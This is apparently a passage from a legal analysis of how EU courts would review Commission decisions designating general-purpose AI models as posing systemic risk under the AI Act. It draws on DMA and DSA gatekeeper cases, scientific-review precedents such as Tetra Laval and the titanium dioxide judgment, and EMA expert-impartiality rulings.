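| Designating a model the provider did not notify, Article 52(1) | The Commission | That the model presents systemic risk. If it can prove that training took more than 10^25 operations, the presumption of high-impact capabilities helps it |
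| Rejecting a claimed exception, Article 52(3) | The provider | That its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk |
| Designating on its own initiative or after an alert, Article 52(4) | The Commission | That the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by Annex XIII |
| Refusing to lift a designation, Article 52(5) | The provider | That new reasons have arisen since the designation |

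The provider must always show that the decision is unlawful, since EU acts are presumed lawful until a court annuls them. Under Article 52(4), however, it can do this by showing that the Commission's evidence does not support the conclusion, without proving that its model is harmless. This does not settle how much latitude judges give the Commission over technical evidence.

The DMA has a similar division. According to PPC Land, the court in Opera's case firmly distinguished quantitative designation, where the company must rebut a presumption, from qualitative designation under Article 3(8), which is for companies that miss the thresholds. The Commission has twelve months as a guideline for qualitative designation and only five to investigate a rebuttal. Article 52(4) of the AI Act resembles the qualitative route, which the Commission used in April 2024 to designate Apple for its tablet operating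 system, iPadOS.

Even where a company carries the burden of proof, the Commission has a duty to investigate. In Opera's case the court held that it must do so diligently and impartially, and must consider relevant material that it has or could reasonably obtain, though it need not seek out everything that might be relevant. An AI provider could invoke this duty if the AI Office had ignored an independent evaluation that weighed against designation.

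### How strong a rebuttal must be

The leading case on rebutting a presumption is *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23). The Commission designated Bytedance as a gatekeeper in September 2023 because TikTok met the DMA's thresholds for value and users. According to *Hearing*, the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the case, Bytedance denied that TikTok had an entrenched and durable position, and also relied on its rights of defence and on equal treatment. The General Court of the European Union (2024) dismissed the action in July 2024.

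Under the DMA, a company must bring "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The General Court took this to mean that the arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in doubt. On appeal, Bytedance argued that it only had to call its status into question, not prove it wrong (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer told the court that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

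As far as is known, the appeal (C-627/24 P) has not been decided. On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, a member of the court who gives independent opinions on how to decide cases, proposed dismissing the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Biondi kept the plausibility standard and asked for arguments that are "genuinely compelling". Biondi also said, in companies' favour, that the Commission cannot reject such arguments without opening a market investigation. The opinion does not bind the judges, and it covers only part of the appeal.

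Article 52(2) of the AI Act shares some of the DMA's wording, including "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally". But it omits "manifestly", and it requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, whereas a company under the DMA need only put the presumption in serious doubt. It also provides for no subsequent market investigation. A provider could argue that the missing word implies a lower standard. The Commission could reply that demonstrating something is harder than casting doubt on it, which seems the better argument. The DMA standard is also very new. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the Bytedance judgment.

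Timing may matter as much as the standard. In Meta's case, the General Court refused to consider an annex about how conversations begin on Messenger, because Meta had not given it to the Commission during the administrative procedure. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", which can fall due before training ends. If the courts were equally strict here, a provider might have to argue its case when it could only forecast the model's capabilities. A provider that failed to notify might lose the chance to claim an exception.

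### Would good alignment results or safeguards count?

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider's arguments should focus on capability. A provider can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models despite the computation used to train it, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. This argument is most plausible for a model that was trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, and now trails the leading models on most tests.

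Microsoft's successful case for Edge is a good example of this kind of rebuttal. Edge had enough users to meet the DMA's thresholds, but in December 2022 it accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. The General Court accepted the comparison. It also accepted that Microsoft had limited control over Edge, because the browser depends on Blink, an engine managed by an outside project. The AI equivalent would be comparable scores for the provider's model and its main rivals, with a technical explanation of the gap.

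Meta offered too little evidence in its challenge over Messenger. It pointed out that 73% of people who used online messaging services used more than one of them. But the figure covered only Germany in a single year, so it was weak evidence about the EU as a whole, and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service. An AI provider that offered one favourable benchmark, in one language and with no tools attached to the model, would face the same objection.

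It is less clear whether a provider can use evidence of good alignment to rebut a designation. On its face, Article 52(2) lets a provider accept that its model is highly capable and still argue that its "specific characteristics" prevent systemic risk. That wording would add little if only arguments about capability counted, and a strong, stable tendency to refuse dangerous requests could reasonably be called a characteristic of a model. But the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, and Recital 110 mentions the removal of guardrails as a source of it. A provider would therefore have to show that the good behaviour survives further training, hostile prompts and use with unfamiliar tools. The argument would also be awkward for a provider that had claimed elsewhere that a model's behaviour is irrelevant to designation.

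Safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, should count for less because they belong to the product and the provider can switch them off. Relying on them would also be circular. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate it, so a provider that escaped the status because of its mitigations would no longer have that duty to maintain them. A court would probably accept safeguards as supporting evidence at most.

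### Designations under the Digital Services Act

Companies fared even worse in the DSA cases. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' goods make it an "online platform" under the DSA. The Commission designated it in April 2023 based on a figure of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando sued (T-348/23), arguing among other things that the designation rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

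The General Court dismissed Zalando's action in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23*. The Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando could not tell which users had been exposed to the outside sellers' goods, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed. The missing evidence counted against Zalando because Zalando was the party that could have supplied it. An AI provider that kept poor records of how its model behaved could face a similar inference, though a court would be less willing to draw it where the Commission has the burden of proof.

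After the ruling, Zalando said that its "highly curated business model" posed no systemic risk of spreading illegal content and that it would appeal, Courthouse News reported. Zalando's argument about risk hardly matters for a DSA designation, because the number of users determines the outcome. Under the AI Act, however, a provider may contest whether its model presents systemic risk.

In T-367/23, Amazon challenged the law itself, relying on several fundamental rights, including property, free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, to contest Article 33(1) of the DSA, which sets the 45 million threshold (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). The General Court dismissed the action in November 2025, holding that the DSA might interfere with these rights but that the interference was justified. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reports that Amazon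 intended to appeal. A similar challenge to Article 51 of the AI Act would probably fare no better, since EU courts give the legislature wide discretion to decide which activities are risky enough to regulate.

Meta and TikTok did win two related cases (T-55/24 and T-58/24) over the annual supervisory fee that the Commission charges designated platforms. In TikTok's case, the General Court of the European Union (2025) explained that the fee depends partly on user numbers. In September 2025 the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions instead of in a delegated act, as the DSA required. The court kept the fees in force for up to twelve months while the Commission adopted the method in a delegated act.

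An AI provider could use these rulings if the Commission created a general scoring system, such as a formula that turns test results into a risk score, and first applied it in a designation. The provider would argue that the system belongs in a delegated act. This argument is weaker than it was for the fees, because the AI Act allows the Commission to update the criteria by delegated act but does not require a fixed method before each designation. The Commission could protect itself by explaining its judgment about the particular model without using a general formula.

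### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these disputes were about counting. An annex to the DMA defines an active Messenger user as someone who takes part in at least one conversation a month, and Meta could look up how many there were. There is no comparable definition of when a model acts autonomously or deceives people, and two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. The companies also could not dispute the thresholds, because the legislature had set them. Zalando's user count was nearly double the threshold, so even a sizeable error would not have changed the outcome, whereas a designation under Article 52(4) has no threshold.

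The Commission's record is more mixed in cases that involved judgment. The court agreed that Messenger was a separate service from Facebook, partly because most people used it through its own app, and that Edge was not an important gateway. It rejected the Commission's reasoning on Marketplace, the only one of these cases that depended entirely on a proxy for something nobody had measured directly. Benchmarks and behavioural tests are also proxies of this kind.

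These judgments also do not show how EU judges would treat a designation below the thresholds. In November 2025 the Commission opened market investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which do not meet the DMA's numerical thresholds. A judgment on such a designation would be a closer precedent for Article 52(4) than any case so far.

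## How closely do EU courts check scientific assessments?

EU courts annul an authority's complex technical judgment only for a "manifest error of assessment". The applicant must produce evidence of an error serious enough to make the judgment implausible. A finding that an AI model is as capable as the most advanced models would almost certainly count as a complex technical judgment.

The authority has no such latitude over plain facts. If the authority wrote in its decision that evaluators had run a test 200 times when they had run it 20 times, the judges would find a factual error, however technical the test was.

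The term "manifest error" is a little misleading because it suggests an error that anyone can see at a glance. The Court of Justice used it roughly that way in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock farming, where it dealt with the scientific complaint very briefly. Judges now examine the science in much more detail, as the General Court did in *Pfizer* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed. The wording of the test hardly changed between the two cases, so the standard paragraph on manifest error is a poor guide to how closely a court will check the science.

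### The duty to examine everything relevant

Much of this checking goes back to a dispute over customs duty on a microscope. The Technical University of Munich imported an electron microscope from Japan and sought an exemption from the duty. EU rules allowed this for scientific instruments unless a European manufacturer made an equivalent one. The Commission consulted a group of experts, decided that a Dutch microscope was equivalent, and refused the exemption. The university went to court in Germany, where the judges doubted whether the EU courts' light review of such decisions protected importers well enough and referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

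In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs discretion when it makes complex technical evaluations. But it held that this discretion makes procedural guarantees more important. The authority must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case", let the person concerned make their views known, and give adequate reasons.

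The Commission had failed on all three counts. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography, the fields in which the university meant to use the microscope, or had asked anyone who did. The university had been given no chance to explain its needs to the experts, and the Commission barely explained in its decision why it considered the two microscopes equivalent. The Court declared the decision invalid without comparing the microscopes itself.

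Later cases followed this pattern. Judges who cannot easily tell whether a technical conclusion is right can still examine how the authority reached it. The duty of careful examination has proved the most demanding of the three guarantees, because a judge who has not studied the subject can hardly decide whether the authority looked at everything relevant.

### Three questions about the evidence

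*Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005) set the test that EU courts now apply to the evidence itself. Tetra Laval, the leading maker of drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards its bottle machines. The General Court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had demanded too much proof and had not respected its discretion.

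The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that discretion over economic matters does not stop judges from reviewing how the Commission interprets economic data. They must ask three questions:

- Is the evidence factually accurate, reliable and consistent?
- Does it contain all the information needed to assess a complex situation?
- Can it support the conclusions that the authority drew from it?

Evidence can pass one of these questions and fail the next. Suppose an authority closes a factory because water samples from a nearby river contain poison. The figures may match the laboratory's records but still be unreliable because somebody stored the samples in dirty bottles. If the bottles were clean, the evidence may still be incomplete because nobody took samples upstream. And if upstream samples contain just as much poison, the evidence is accurate and complete but cannot support the conclusion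 that the factory is to blame.

The Court added that this review is especially necessary when an authority makes a prediction. The Commission's case against Tetra Laval depended on a long chain of cause and effect, and a longer chain requires better evidence for each link. A designation would often involve prediction too, because systemic risk includes foreseeable harm.

Although the test comes from merger law, EU courts now use it for banking supervision, chemicals and other technical fields.

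### What a court may not do

In a case about French savings accounts, the General Court stated the *Tetra Laval* test correctly but went too far in applying it. Crédit lyonnais, a French bank, had to transfer part of its customers' regulated savings to a public institution, the Caisse des dépôts et consignations. The bank wanted to exclude this money from its leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. The European Central Bank (ECB) had discretion over whether to allow this, and it let Crédit lyonnais exclude 66% of the money but not the remaining 34%.

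One of the ECB's reasons was the risk of "fire sales". Customers could withdraw their savings at any time, and the bank would have to pay them before it had settled accounts with the Caisse, so in a crisis it might have to sell assets quickly at a bad price. The General Court thought this risk too low to justify the refusal, which it annulled in 2021.

The Court of Justice reversed that judgment in May 2023, in *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (C-389/21 P). According to its press release, *The Court confirms the ECB's refusal* (2023), the General Court was wrong to weigh the same factors differently from the ECB and prefer its own answer. It had not found any of the ECB's facts to be inaccurate, unreliable or inconsistent, or identified any relevant information that the ECB had left out. To annul the decision, it would have had to show that the ECB's answer was manifestly wrong. The Court of Justice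 then decided the case itself and ruled against the bank.

This was the bank's second case against the ECB, and the ECB won it after losing the first. The General Court had annulled an earlier refusal in 2018, and the ECB had responded with a new decision based on a more detailed method.

Two months after *Crédit lyonnais*, the Court of Justice corrected the General Court again in *Commission v CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P). The Commission had blocked a merger between two British mobile networks, Three and O2. The General Court annulled the prohibition, partly because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of harm to competition. The Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to show that such harm was more likely than not. Judges therefore may not raise the standard of proof, just as they may not substitute their own assessment. The more-likely-than-not standard is specific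 to merger law and does not automatically apply to other decisions.

Both judgments help an authority that has written down what it considered and why, but they are much less help to one that has overlooked something.

### The titanium dioxide case

The leading recent case on overlooked evidence concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, plastics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The proposal went to the European Chemicals Agency's expert Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC). In its September 2017 opinion, adopted by consensus, the RAC chose a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen.

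The Commission followed the RAC in a regulation of October 2019. The classification covered powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less. Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. According to the General Court's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), five national governments, the European Parliament, the Council and the chemicals agency intervened on the Commission's side.

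#### The rat study and the density value

The RAC had relied mainly on the Heinrich study, a 1990s experiment in which rats breathed very fine titanium dioxide dust for about two years. Many developed lung tumours, but the cause was hard to determine. Cells in the lungs swallow dust particles and carry them away, but with enough dust this clearing fails, the lungs become inflamed, and tumours may follow. Other kinds of dust can have the same effect, so if the rats' lungs were badly overloaded, the study would be poor evidence that titanium dioxide causes cancer.

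So the RAC had to estimate the overload. It used the Morrow calculation, which compares the volume of the dust with the capacity of the clearing cells. The volume is the dust's mass divided by its density. If a rat's lungs hold 40 milligrams of dust, the dust takes up 10 cubic millimetres at 4 grams per cubic centimetre, roughly the density of solid titanium dioxide, and 20 cubic millimetres at half that density. A lower density therefore means a greater overload and a less reliable study.

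The RAC used the standard density of single particles in its calculation, and concluded that the overload was acceptable and the Heinrich study reliable. But particles as small as those in the study tend to stick together in clumps (agglomeration). A clump has gaps, so it is less dense than its particles and takes up more room in the lungs.

#### The annulment of 2022

The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the court found that the RAC, in considering density, had not taken into account the characteristics of the particles tested, their tendency to clump, or the greater volume of the clumps. The RAC's calculation was therefore flawed, which undermined its reason for trusting the study. The Commission had adopted the RAC's opinion, and an authority that relies on outside experts in this way is responsible for their errors.

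The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) also describes a second ground for the annulment. The classification rules cover only substances with an "intrinsic property to cause cancer". In the General Court's view, the tumours came from the quantity of dust in the lungs rather than any property of titanium dioxide itself.

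France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had exceeded the limits of permissible review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

#### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta agreed with them in February 2025. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), a commentary by an industry-side lawyer, quotes her view that the courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". She argued that the legislation makes the Commission the final interpreter of uncertain science, and that the General Court should have asked only whether the RAC had objectively examined the factors it needed to determine the density. She thought the RAC had done so, because it knew about the clumping and still considered the standard value appropriate, and that the General Court had simply disagreed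 with its conclusion.

Ćapeta had some sympathy for the complaint that the RAC never clearly explained this choice. But she thought a poor explanation does not prove that an expert committee ignored something. Judges could still annul a classification if the Commission's choice were "scientifically impossible". Kila's objection that impossibility is extremely hard to prove seems fair. A company can often show that an assumption is unlikely or badly supported, but it can hardly ever show that no scientist could hold it.

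She also thought that treating one study as decisive was incompatible with the "weight of evidence" approach required by the legislation, in which experts consider all the available information together. She would have interpreted "intrinsic properties" to include hazards that come from a substance's form or physical state.

#### The judgment of 1 August 2025

The Court of Justice (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P) accepted half of the appellants' argument but dismissed their appeals. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the General Court exceeded the limits of its review by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, because that question required a scientific assessment that was not for judges to make.

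But the General Court had also held that the RAC failed to take all relevant factors into account, and the Court of Justice agreed. Authorities with discretion must be able to show the court that they "actually exercised" it. According to Kila, the Court of Justice found nothing in the RAC's opinion showing that the RAC had properly considered clumping before it chose the standard density. Scientific uncertainty about clumping did not excuse this failure. The Court of Justice therefore replaced the faulty part of the General Court's reasoning and left the annulment in place.

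Ćapeta was willing to assume that the experts had considered a factor they evidently knew about, but the Court of Justice wanted their opinion to show that they had. A gap in the written record therefore now counts against the authority.

The judges also allowed the General Court to call the Heinrich study decisive. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), a note by the law firm ALTIUS, explains that a study can be decisive without being the only evidence. The RAC had considered other studies, but they played a supporting role. An authority may give one piece of evidence more weight than the rest, but an error in that piece can then lead a court to annul the whole decision. Here the error was in a single input to a calculation about the Heinrich study.

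The Court did not decide what an "intrinsic property" is. The General Court had discussed that question only for completeness, so the answer could not change the outcome.

### Checking and second-guessing

Judges may find a manifest error in a technical assessment, which ALTIUS calls negative review, but they may not determine the correct result, which it calls positive review. So they could fault the RAC for ignoring clumps, but could not tell it which density to use.

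The same note concedes that this line is hard to maintain, because finding an error often requires a judge to consider the same factors that determine the right answer. Academic critics go further, arguing that a judge cannot hold that the RAC should have considered clumping without first accepting that clumping matters to lung overload, which is already a scientific judgment. Some also think the Court of Justice misread the 2022 judgment. On their reading, the General Court never picked a density and said only that the RAC could not presume the standard one, which is roughly what the Court of Justice itself said.

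The consumer group foodwatch attacks the ruling from the opposite direction. Its *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* calls the judgment contradictory because the Court found that the lower court had exceeded its powers but still upheld the result. Foodwatch expects companies to bring more challenges of this kind. It also complains that the industry refused for years to give the chemicals agency adequate information on the finest forms of the pigment, and so benefited from an information gap it had helped create.

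The charge of contradiction is too strong, because appeal courts regularly uphold a result for a different reason from the lower court's. The academic criticism is better, since the two kinds of review do overlap, but the distinction still has a practical effect after the judgment, mainly for an authority that wants to try again. If the judges had fixed the density, the RAC would have had to use their value in any new opinion. They did not, so it may consider clumping and choose the standard value again if it can justify the choice.

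It also affects how a company would frame its case. In *Crédit lyonnais*, the General Court weighed the same factors as the ECB and reached a different view, which it was not allowed to do. In the titanium dioxide case, the court could point to a factor missing from the experts' reasoning. A company's lawyers will therefore try to present every disagreement as an omission. They will argue that the authority failed to consider what a study implied, not just that it gave the study too little weight. Judges can reject some of these arguments because, according to ALTIUS, the missing element must be one that could have altered the overall assessment and made the decision implausible.

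Some academics would instead have judges treat an error as manifest if it defied logic or departed from mainstream science, and leave genuine scientific controversies to the experts. Judges would then be more open about the fact that they look at substance. But this test works best in a settled science. It would give an authority considerable freedom in a young field like AI evaluation, where there is less of a mainstream to depart from.

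### Known properties and missing links

The titanium dioxide judgment built on *Commission v Bilbaína de Alquitranes* (C-691/15 P, 2017). In that case, the Commission had classified a type of coal tar pitch as very toxic to aquatic life. Pitch is a mixture of many substances, and nobody had adequate test results for the whole mixture. The Commission therefore estimated the pitch's toxicity by adding up 16 of its constituents, weighted by how toxic each one was, using a method set out in the legislation.

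The sum in effect assumed that all of these constituents would dissolve in water. They made up 9.2% of the pitch, but according to the Commission's own file, no more than 0.0014% of the pitch would dissolve. Most of the toxic material would stay in the pitch, where fish would not encounter it. The General Court found the assumption unrealistic and annulled the classification, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment.

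The Commission reasonably argued that it had used the prescribed method, which did not mention solubility. The Court of Justice held that the Commission still had to consider other relevant factors. An authority therefore cannot rely on a standard procedure if it knows something about the particular substance that makes the result misleading. Some scholars regard *Bilbaína* as among the most intrusive judgments in this area, because the judges came very close to making the assessment themselves. However, the low solubility was not scientifically disputed, and the Commission already had the figure.

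*Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00), decided by the General Court in 2002, concerns how an authority gets from scientific findings to a conclusion. The Commission had withdrawn authorisations for several appetite suppressants related to amphetamine. Its expert committee had accepted them in 1996 but opposed them in 1999. Between those years, medical opinion on how to judge the effectiveness of such medicines changed, but no significant new data on these medicines appeared.

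The General Court said that it could check the committee's reasoning but could not replace the committee's scientific assessment with its own. In particular, it could check whether the opinion contained "a comprehensible link" between the scientific findings and the conclusions. In a controversial case, the committee also had to name the main reports it relied on and, if its view differed significantly from the companies' evidence, explain why. A committee that changes its mind on the same data will find it especially hard to give such an explanation.

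The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003, but only because the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the authorisations, and it did not examine the rest of the reasoning. The requirement of a comprehensible link has still survived, and it fits well with the last of the *Tetra Laval* questions. A judge can apply it without much technical knowledge, for example by noticing that a scientific opinion lists studies and then makes a recommendation without explaining how the studies support it.

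### Who benefits from close review?

Two legal scholars studied how the EU courts reviewed risk regulation, such as rules on chemicals, pesticides and medicines, between 2010 and 2020. They found 102 rulings on the merits in cases that challenged the validity of such measures. Of these, 89 were actions for annulment against measures below the level of legislation:

| Who brought the action | Number of rulings |
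|---|---|
| Companies and other economic actors | 68 |
| Public interest applicants | 14 |
| Member states | 7 |
| Total | 89 |

Most of the 14 public interest cases were about access to documents. Excluding access disputes and cases brought by member states, there were 60 challenges from industry and only 4 from public interest applicants. When private applicants challenged the measures themselves, their most common complaint was manifest error, which they raised 33 times, compared with 14 for the duty to give reasons and 5 for the precautionary principle.

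The scholars argue that this kind of review favours industry. Companies supply much of the science that the authorities rely on, because they must submit studies to get a product approved. If the decision goes against them, they can sue and argue that the authority neglected their studies. Judges respond to the arguments before them, so they check closely whether the authority considered the applicant's evidence and hardly ask whether it considered anyone else's. An environmental group may have submitted equally good evidence during a public consultation, but it usually has no standing to complain that the authority ignored it. The scholars also suspect that the threat of litigation makes the Commission pay more attention to the parties most likely to sue.

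One of their examples is *ICL-IP*, a case about an industrial solvent. The company complained that the authorities had ignored information it had sent them. The General Court devoted 58 paragraphs to this complaint, went through the chemicals agency's replies to the company's comments, and found that the agency had dealt with those comments. The company lost, but the court did not use anyone else's comments in its reasoning.

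The scholars want judges to ask how widely an authority gathered its evidence, and to defer to it more if it did so properly. If standing stays as narrow as it is now, they want less intrusive review in general.

The opposing view is that authorities most need checking when the facts are complex. Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented the titanium dioxide manufacturers, welcomed the 2025 judgment as confirmation that factual complexity does not bar judicial review, and said Ćapeta's approach would have drastically reduced that review. Kila argues that Ćapeta's approach would have left judges with a superficial check of whether the authorities had followed the procedure, and that a decision with serious consequences for an industry needs reasoning that a court can meaningfully review. Both write from the industry's side, and Mayer Brown's clients won the case. But a consumer group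 that wanted to show that an authority had been too lenient would need the same close review, though it would struggle to get into court.

Both positions have some merit. The figures clearly show who sues, but the scholars acknowledge that the EU authorities win most of the cases. In a dispute about insecticides that harm bees, for example, Bayer complained that the EU's food safety agency had neglected its studies. The General Court found that the agency had considered them and that they could not have changed the outcome. The imbalance in who sues comes mainly from the rules on standing, so weaker review would make it harder for companies to challenge the evidence without making it easier for environmental groups. But the scholars are surely right that a court that hears one side's complaints about the evidence will mostly see the gaps that side points out.

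Their criticism applies less strongly to a designation under the AI Act because it concerns general rules, such as a classification that binds everyone who sells a chemical, where many people besides the applicant have an interest in the science. A designation is an individual decision about one provider's model, and even the critics accept that in such decisions the duty of careful examination exists partly to protect the company concerned, as it protected the university in Munich. The imbalance would remain, however, because civil society groups could rarely challenge a refusal to designate.

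### The tests in short

- **Accuracy:** the facts must be correct, and the evidence must be reliable and consistent (*Tetra Laval*).
- **Completeness:** the authority must consider all relevant factors, including known properties that a standard method leaves out (*Tetra Laval*, *Bilbaína*).
- **Support:** the evidence must be capable of supporting the conclusion, with a comprehensible link between the two (*Tetra Laval*, *Artegodan*).
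- **Fair procedure:** the authority must examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the party concerned and give adequate reasons (*Technische Universität München*).
- **A written record:** the authority must be able to show that it really considered the factors that matter, even where the science is uncertain (titanium dioxide).
- **No substitution:** judges may not replace a defensible technical assessment with their own (*Crédit lyonnais*, *CK Telecoms*, titanium dioxide).

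## How independent must the experts be?

A court can annul a designation because of who advised the Commission, even if the advice was scientifically sound. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU institutions handle their affairs impartially. This right forbids officials and experts to show personal prejudice (subjective impartiality) and requires safeguards that "exclude any legitimate doubt as to possible bias" (objective impartiality).

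A provider would nearly always rely on objective impartiality, because it only has to point to an expert's job, contracts or role in the procedure, not prove what the expert thought or said.

The leading cases concern the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its committee on human medicines gives an opinion on a drug, sometimes after consulting a group of outside experts, and the Commission then decides. The AI Act divides the work between experts and the Commission in a similar way.

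### Dr August Wolff: an adviser from the other side

The German company Dr August Wolff sells Linoladiol N, an oestrogen cream for menopausal women. The German medicines authority refused to renew the cream's authorisation in 2005, and the company sued. In 2012, while the case was pending, the German authorities asked EMA's committee for an opinion on the cream. The committee chose an employee of the German medicines authority as chief rapporteur, the member with the main role in preparing the opinion. In August 2014 the Commission limited treatment to four weeks and ruled out repeat use.

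In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 27 March 2019* (C-680/16 P), the Court of Justice annulled that decision as far as it concerned the company's authorisations. The Court found that outside observers could reasonably suspect that the German authority was pursuing its own dispute through the EU procedure. The rapporteur's actual conduct did not matter. The Court also found it insufficient that the committee could appoint a co-rapporteur, that it had used other rapporteurs for the re-examination, and that EU law forbids governments to give committee members improper instructions.

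The company had also complained that the rapporteur personally recommended revoking the authorisation, which was harsher than the committee's view. The Court did not rule on this complaint. The case therefore concerns an employer's stake in a dispute and does not establish that experts must stand aside because they have already expressed an opinion.

### Pharma Mar: a distant link to industry

Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, applied to sell Aplidin, a drug for a bone marrow cancer. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s committee opposed the application and consulted an advisory group of eleven experts and two patient representatives before confirming its view. Two of the experts were professors at a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre that counted as a pharmaceutical company under EMA's rules. The General Court treated the whole hospital as a pharmaceutical company and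 annulled the refusal in 2020.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P). The ruling records Estonia's point that its only university hospital employs 4,656 people, of whom four make medicines. Excluding everyone at such hospitals could leave EMA short of specialists. But the Court added that people who work for or collaborate with the commercial unit may not advise EMA.

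The Court sent the case back without deciding whether one expert's own work on rival drugs was a conflict. Before that question was decided, the Commission revoked its refusal in July 2024 because of an expert's conflict of interest, according to PharmTech (2024). MedPath's *European Commission to Cover PharmaMar's Costs in Plitidepsin Case Against EMA* reports that the expert was also a chief investigator at XNK Therapeutics, which was developing a rival product. The General Court then closed the case and ordered the Commission to pay Pharma Mar's costs. The refusal did not stand, despite the ruling that university hospitals are not drug companies.

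### D & A Pharma: experts who work on a rival product

D & A Pharma sought authorisation for Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After a negative opinion, it asked EMA to re-examine the opinion, and the committee convened an ad hoc group of experts. One was running a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and a second was a consultant to the drug makers Lundbeck and Janssen. The General Court found no breach of impartiality because the group had reached its conclusions collectively, neither expert had led it, and the company could not point to any biased statement.

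The Court of Justice rejected all of these reasons in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (C-291/22 P, March 2024). It held that an ordinary member can have considerable influence on a discussion, and that a joint opinion does not remove that influence. Companies cannot be expected to prove what somebody said in a confidential meeting. An expert who is running an industry-sponsored trial of a rival product must not even join the discussion, because the sponsor stands to gain from a refusal.

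The General Court had also been too quick to find that the two drugs were not rivals. AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop, but a doctor might well switch a patient from one to the other.

The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the committee had not consulted the experts that EMA's own guidelines required, without finally deciding whether either expert had a conflict. In those published guidelines, EMA promised that the committee would "systematically" consult the standing expert group for the relevant field if a company made a reasoned request in good time. An authority that publishes such a rule generally has to follow it. Alcohol dependence belongs to psychiatry, which had a standing group, but the committee used an ad hoc group because it thought that group was better suited to its questions.

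The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach to experts who advise courts. In *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v Iceland* (2007), a child with severe disabilities claimed damages for negligence at a public hospital. Iceland's Supreme Court relied on the opinion of a state medical board. Some of the board's members worked for that hospital, and the human rights court found a breach of the right to a fair trial. The ruling concerns trials, so it does not apply directly to a Commission procedure. It would matter more if the General Court appointed its own expert to examine AI tests.

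### The rules for the scientific panel

Under Article 68 of the AI Act, panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one whose model is under discussion. They may not take instructions, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must manage and prevent conflicts of interest. As written, these rules are stricter than medicines law, which prohibits only interests that could affect an expert's impartiality.

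*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. During their term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". This wording probably exempts harmless contracts, such as a chatbot subscription, but people could still dispute which contracts are harmless.

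The ban does not cover the period before the term, so a researcher could leave an AI company in May and join the panel in June. The declaration of interests partly fills this gap. Experts must declare anything that others might reasonably see as compromising, including the circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks.

According to the European Commission, all 60 places are filled. Most members work in academia, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The ban on contracts refers to the expert, not the expert's employer. A member whose institute sells evaluations to AI companies might therefore comply with the wording and still leave the kind of doubt that mattered in *D & A Pharma*.

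#### How the panel adopts an alert

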